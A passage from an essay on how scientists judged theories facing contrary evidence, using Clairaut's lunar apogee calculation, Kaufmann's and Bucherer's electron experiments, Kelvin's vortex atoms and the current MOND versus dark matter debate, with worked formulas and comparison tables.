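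Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematician of the time, had found the same gap. He had left some terms out of his calculation, but he checked them and judged them far too small to matter. He concluded that gravity does not follow Newton's law exactly. Clairaut proposed adding a second force that weakens with the fourth power of the distance. Jean d'Alembert, who also calculated only half the observed motion, kept the law because it had explained other irregularities of the Moon so well. According to *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025), he suspected that a separate force, such as magnetism, was also acting.

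Clairaut's extra force could have been checked at once. To supply the missing motion, it had to be about 0.42% as strong as gravity at the Moon's distance, which is 60 Earth radii. Its strength relative to gravity is proportional to the inverse square of the distance, so if it acted from the Earth's centre, it would be 0.0042 × 60², or about 15, times as strong as gravity at the Earth's surface. That would have contradicted Newton's finding that a single inverse-square force explains both the Moon's motion and a falling stone's.

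In 1749 Clairaut found that he needed no extra force. He had first put a rough formula for the Moon's changing distance into his equations, which gave Newton's result. *Teorie lunari, effemeridi e sistemi di coordinate* (2012) explains that he then saw he needed a better one.

Later notation makes it clear why this mattered so much. Let *m* be the length of the month divided by the length of the year, or 0.0748. For a nearly circular orbit, the apogee's advance in one month is

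360° × (¾*m*² + 225/32 *m*³ + 4071/128 *m*⁴ + …).

| Terms included | Advance in a month |
|---|---|
| First | 1.51° |
| First two | 2.57° |
| First three | 2.93° |
| Observed | 3.04° |

The second term is 70% of the first. The extra factor of *m*, about 1/13, would by itself make it a thirteenth as large, but its coefficient is more than nine times that of the first term. Euler was wrong to judge the neglected terms small, though the size of *m* made that a natural judgement.

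The contrary evidence therefore came from an error in the calculation, and neither the observations nor the core of the theory had to change. Clairaut's success became strong evidence for the theory, because he had matched the apogee's motion without fitting anything to it. At Euler's suggestion, the St Petersburg Academy had set a prize question on whether the Moon's irregularities were compatible with Newton's theory. *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth* (2022) reports that Clairaut won the prize in 1751. Euler wrote to him that one could only now regard the inverse-square law as "solidly established".

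The predictions did not improve as quickly. *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre* notes that the new lunar theories were about as accurate as one Pierre Le Monnier published in 1746. Tobias Mayer's tables were partly fitted to observations, so they could not show whether gravity alone explained the Moon's motion. As late as 1818, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a prize for lunar tables based only on the law of gravity.

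Euler also drew a bolder lesson, writing that if a calculation from Newton's theory disagreed with the observations, one would always be justified in doubting the calculation before the theory. That rule would have failed for Mercury's orbit, which turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, because there the theory itself was wrong.

### Kaufmann's electrons

Around 1900 physicists found that fast electrons are harder to deflect than slow ones, as if their mass increased with speed. Weinstein (2012), in *Variation of Mass with Velocity*, sets out the rival explanations. Max Abraham treated the electron as a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. In Hendrik Lorentz's theory, the electron became shorter in its direction of motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the electron's behaviour, without assuming anything about its shape, from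 the two principles of special relativity: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and so is the speed of light.

Let β be the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and *m*₀ its mass at low speed. For a sideways push, Lorentz and Einstein both got

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − β²),

while Abraham got

*m* = *m*₀ × 3/(4β²) × [(1 + β²)/(2β) × ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1].

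Alfred Bucherer, a physicist in Bonn, had proposed a third formula in 1904. The formulas give these masses as multiples of *m*₀:

| Speed (light = 1) | Abraham | Lorentz and Einstein | Bucherer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.29 | 1.74 |

Each theory had the same single free parameter, the electron's charge-to-mass ratio at low speed, so a penalty for parameters could not help to choose between them.

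Walter Kaufmann sent electrons from radium through parallel electric and magnetic fields. The two fields bent the electrons' paths in different directions, so electrons of different speeds traced a curve on a photographic plate. In 1906 he concluded that the curve was incompatible with the formula of Lorentz and Einstein.

Max Planck, who supported relativity, reanalyzed Kaufmann's data by another method and found no error in the calculations. But he thought the measurements were too imprecise to be conclusive, according to *Defining of three-dimensional acceleration and inertial mass leading to the simple form* (2019).

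Einstein answered in a 1907 review article. He accepted Kaufmann's calculations and admitted that Abraham's and Bucherer's theories fitted the curve better. He wrote that only a wider range of observations could show whether the deviation came from an unknown source of error or from a fault in relativity. He also thought the rival theories improbable, because no theory that covered a wider range of phenomena supported their assumptions about the electron.

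His second reason was a good one, because relativity had already explained a different measurement, of light in moving water, which Abraham's rigid-sphere theory did not cover. Moving water adds only a fraction of its own speed to light travelling with it. In 1907 Max von Laue showed that Einstein's rule for adding speeds gives this fraction as 1 − 1/*n*², where *n* measures how much water slows light. For *n* = 1.33 this is about 0.43, which is what Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had measured in 1886.

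How much Kaufmann's result should have counted against relativity depends on how likely his apparatus was to be faulty. Suppose that with a sound apparatus, the result had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring if relativity was true and was almost certain if Abraham's theory was true. If we were sure the apparatus was sound, the result would make the odds 1,000 times worse for relativity. But suppose there was a 1 in 5 chance of a hidden fault, and that such a fault would produce a deviation like this half the time. The chance of the result under relativity is then about 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 10, and the odds get only about ten times worse.

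Bucherer tested the formulas with a different apparatus in 1908. He set electric and magnetic fields at right angles, so that their forces on an electron cancelled at one speed and only electrons of that speed passed straight through. He used each formula to calculate the electron's charge-to-mass ratio at low speed from the deflection. The right formula should give the same ratio for all electrons. If Einstein's formula was right, the ratio calculated with Abraham's would change by about 6% between 0.32 and 0.69 times the speed of light.

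Einstein's formula gave the steady value. In September 1908 Bucherer wrote to Einstein that he had proved the relativity principle "beyond any doubt". Planck had told Einstein in 1906 that Bucherer sharply opposed the principle, and Bucherer said in another letter that the result had surprised him, because he still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began.

Bucherer's proof was weaker than he thought. In 1938 the physicists Zahn and Spees re-examined the early experiments and found that his way of selecting speeds had been too coarse to distinguish clearly between the formulas. Experimenters reached about 1% accuracy in 1940, and the result again agreed with Einstein.

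Blaming the apparatus can save any theory for a while. Einstein's defence was reasonable because he named the kind of evidence that could prove him wrong, and others could collect it.

### Atoms made of vortices

In January 1867 Peter Guthrie Tait, a physicist in Edinburgh, showed his friend William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, a box that puffed out smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that whirling rings like these could never form or disappear in a perfect fluid, one without friction. In *On Vortex Atoms* (1867), Kelvin proposed that atoms are such rings in a perfect fluid that fills all space.

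The idea explained why atoms last, since the rings can't break, and why elements differ, since their rings have different knots and links. A ring can also vibrate, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Kelvin suggested that sodium's pair of yellow lines came from two linked rings. James Clerk Maxwell praised the theory in 1875 because its supporters could not invent a new force for each new fact. He wrote that once a ring was moving, the laws of the fluid determined all its properties.

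More than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists worked on the theory over the next thirty years. Kragh (2002) gives its history in *The Vortex Atom*. Michelson thought the theory "ought to be true even if it is not". But physicists had largely given it up by about 1890, and the electron, discovered in 1897, became the new starting point for theories of the atom.

Counting parameters would not have revealed how flexible the theory was, because the fluid had only a density. The flexibility came from the choice of rings. The mathematician William Clifford objected that someone had to set at least 63 different kinds of ring in motion, one for each known element. Falconer (2019), in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, says that the theory's enthusiasts ignored him. The theory did not specify which knot was chlorine. It could in principle explain chlorine's spectrum and atomic weight,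 but Kragh points out that it could have explained any other spectrum and weight just as well.

Working out what followed from the core alone would have given a better warning. The core implied that atoms are permanent, which chemists already believed, but it gave hardly any numbers that experimenters could compare with measurements. In the 1880s the younger physicist J. J. Thomson did derive that the molecules of a gas should move more slowly as the gas gets hotter, whereas in the ordinary theory of gases they move faster. He suggested an experiment to decide between the two theories, but apparently nobody carried it out.

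The evidence against the theory also touched its core. The theory explained neither gravity nor why matter is so much denser than the fluid, and Maxwell found a further problem in the heating of gases. A gas needs more heat to warm up by one degree if it is free to expand. If energy spreads equally over *f* independent ways of moving, the ratio between the two amounts of heat is

1 + 2/*f*.

At the time, physicists expected *f* = 6 for a molecule of two atoms, which gives a ratio of 1.33, while experiments gave 1.41. But a ring of continuous fluid can vibrate in infinitely many ways. These vibrations were meant to explain the spectra, but they leave *f* without a limit, so the ratio should be very close to 1, even further from the measured value.

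This objection was weaker than it looked. J. J. Thomson replied that energy does not spread equally, and quantum theory later showed he was right on this point. The ordinary theory of gases also gave the wrong ratio and survived.

Stability was a more serious problem. Helmholtz had proved that a ring could not disappear, but not that it would keep its shape when disturbed. Ten years after he first tackled the problem, Kelvin had proved stability only for a single straight column of whirling fluid. Around 1887 he came to believe that the rings were unstable. Atoms made of them would not last, which removed the main reason for proposing the theory.

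The way the theory developed was another bad sign. In 1883 William Hicks introduced rings with hollow cores, and he also considered cores denser than the surrounding fluid. He admitted that having two basic substances instead of one made the theory less simple. The hollow rings could vibrate in so many ways that they could reproduce almost any feature of a spectrum. The change failed Lakatos's test because it made the theory more flexible without adding a successful prediction.

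Supporters kept asking for more time. Tait thought a full treatment of two colliding rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. Clairaut's theory of the Moon was unfinished too, but he knew what number his calculation had to produce, and a wrong answer would have counted against Newton's theory. Tait and his colleagues could not say what measurement their mathematics would lead to.

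Work on the vortex atom proved useful in other ways. It led Tait to start classifying knots, the study of which is now a branch of mathematics, and J. J. Thomson reused his calculations on rings of vortices in his 1904 electron model of the atom. So someone who pursued the vortex atom without believing in it would have had little to regret.

### Changing gravity instead of adding matter

Stars and gas in the outer parts of a galaxy move too fast to be held by the gravity of the matter astronomers can see. Most astronomers conclude that galaxies also contain unseen "dark" matter. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of gravity instead. In his theory, modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, the usual law fails where accelerations are far below a new constant, *a*₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared.

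If *g* is the acceleration that Newton's law gives, the actual acceleration *a* in this weak region satisfies *a*² = *g* × *a*₀. For a star that circles a mass *M* at distance *r* with speed *v*, *a* is *v*²/*r* and *g* is *GM*/*r*², where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. The distance then cancels out:

*v*⁴ = *GMa*₀.

The speed should therefore stay the same however far out you look, and a galaxy with 16 times the mass should turn twice as fast. If a galaxy's stars and gas have 60 billion times the Sun's mass, the speed should be about 176 km per second.

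Observations agree well with both results. *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025) adds that the same constant works for faint, spread-out galaxies, where the difference from Newton's law is large. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) argues against MOND but calls its predictions for disc galaxies unparalleled.

MOND has a little more freedom than its single constant suggests, because Milgrom's idea leaves theorists to choose the function that describes how gravity passes from the ordinary law to the new one. Dark matter allows much more freedom. Describing a galaxy's dark matter usually takes at least two numbers, its density and its extent, so 100 galaxies need at least 200. Computer simulations of how galaxies form narrow the range of these numbers, but the core claim that unseen matter exists doesn't obviously explain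 why the visible matter alone predicts the speeds so well.

MOND does worse outside galaxies. In galaxy clusters it still leaves roughly half the mass unaccounted for, a problem that *Revisiting the missing mass problem in MOND for nearby galaxy clusters* (2026) is among the latest to address. Some supporters add a heavy kind of neutrino to make up the difference, and *How does a MOND cosmology fare on Gpc scales?* (2026) simulates a universe containing such neutrinos. Adding them weakens the original case for MOND, which was that it removed the need for unseen matter.

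The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, is also hard for MOND to explain. Sound waves in the early gas left a pattern in this radiation, which shows up as a series of peaks when astronomers plot the pattern's strength against size. In 1999 the astronomer Stacy McGaugh predicted that without dark matter the second peak would be low compared with the first, and it was. But without dark matter the third peak should have been lower still, and it was about as high as the second. In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a version of MOND that matches the peaks. It contains new fields that behave much like dark matter in the early universe, so the match is largely accommodation.

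Tests in the Solar System avoid many of these complications. *A Quality Framework* reports that radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn shows no sign of the small distortion that the usual form of MOND implies. One can choose a function that makes the distortion small enough, but that function fits the galaxies badly. The combined disagreement is 8.7 times the expected error.

Pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances offer another test of MOND. For a total mass equal to the Sun's, the acceleration falls to *a*₀ at about 7,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. There should be far too little dark matter between the two stars to affect them. The Galaxy's pull limits MOND's effect, but gravity should still seem about 1.4 times as strong as Newton's law predicts. Orbital speed is proportional to the square root of the force, so the stars should orbit nearly 20%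 faster. Newton's law gives a relative speed of only about 360 metres per second at that distance, so astronomers are looking for an increase of about 70 metres per second.

They disagree about whether it is there.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| A 2024 analysis of many pairs | Rules out MOND at 16 times the expected error |
| 32 pairs with precise speeds, 2025 | Broadly consistent with Newton |
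| 36 pairs with precise speeds, 2026 | Gravity 1.6 ± 0.2 times Newton's, in favour of MOND |
| *A Quality Framework*, February 2026 | No evidence for MOND |
| *No Gravitational Anomaly*, March 2026 | No departure from Newton |

The last of these is *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026), which also describes the two studies with precise speeds. Taken at face value, the result of 1.6 ± 0.2 makes MOND's 1.4 about 55 times as probable as Newton's 1. But another result rules MOND out at 16 times the expected error. They can't both be right, so at least one side has underestimated its errors. A hidden third star, for example, makes a pair seem to move too fast. *How does a MOND cosmology fare on Gpc scales?* lists three further recent studies that favour Newton, one of which attributes the earlier positive results to how the pairs were selected. Supporters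 of MOND have accused their critics of biasing the analysis towards Newton.

Dark matter is the more probable explanation on present evidence, because clusters and the microwave background seem to need something like it even if MOND is right about galaxies. But the rule that Milgrom found still needs explaining, so MOND remains worth pursuing even for someone who doubts it. A third theory might explain the rule, with dark matter that somehow reproduces it inside galaxies. The double stars are the best test of MOND, because dark matter can't affect the result there.

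### Which signs separated the winners from the loser

| Theory | Fit at first | Adjustable parameters | Obtained without fitting | Contrary evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | About equal to Ptolemy's | As many as Ptolemy's | The planets' link with the Sun, the lengths of the backward arcs | No shift of the stars, their apparent size | Right that the Earth moves |
| Newton's theory of the Moon | Half the apogee's motion | None for the apogee | Other irregularities of the Moon | An unfinished calculation | The law stood |
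| Special relativity | Worse than Abraham's | As many as Abraham's | The speed of light in moving water | One type of experiment | Later experiments agreed |
| Vortex atom | Few numbers to compare | Few, but any choice of knots | Permanent atoms, if the rings were stable | Gravity, heating of gases, stability | Physicists gave it up |
| MOND | Very good in galaxies, poor in clusters | One constant and a function | The rotation of many galaxies | Clusters, microwave background, Saturn, perhaps double stars | Undecided |

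The three successful theories each gave definite results without being adjusted to produce them, while the vortex atom gave almost none. The main objections to the successful theories also depended on assumptions that someone could test separately, about the stars' distance, a neglected term or an apparatus. Elegance, a poor initial fit and a shortage of adjustable parameters did not distinguish the successful theories from the vortex atom.

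MOND shows the first good sign more clearly than Copernicus's theory did. It looks worse on the second, because the objections to it come from several unrelated kinds of observation, and correcting one mistaken assumption would not remove them all.

Five cases prove very little, and only four of them have an outcome. Suppose a sign has nothing to do with success, and a coin toss decides whether each theory has it. The sign has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in all three winners and absent from the loser. Anyone who tries ten such signs has nearly an even chance of finding at least one that seems to work. The signs also look clearer in hindsight. Clairaut's second calculation, for example, showed which of Euler's assumptions to doubt.
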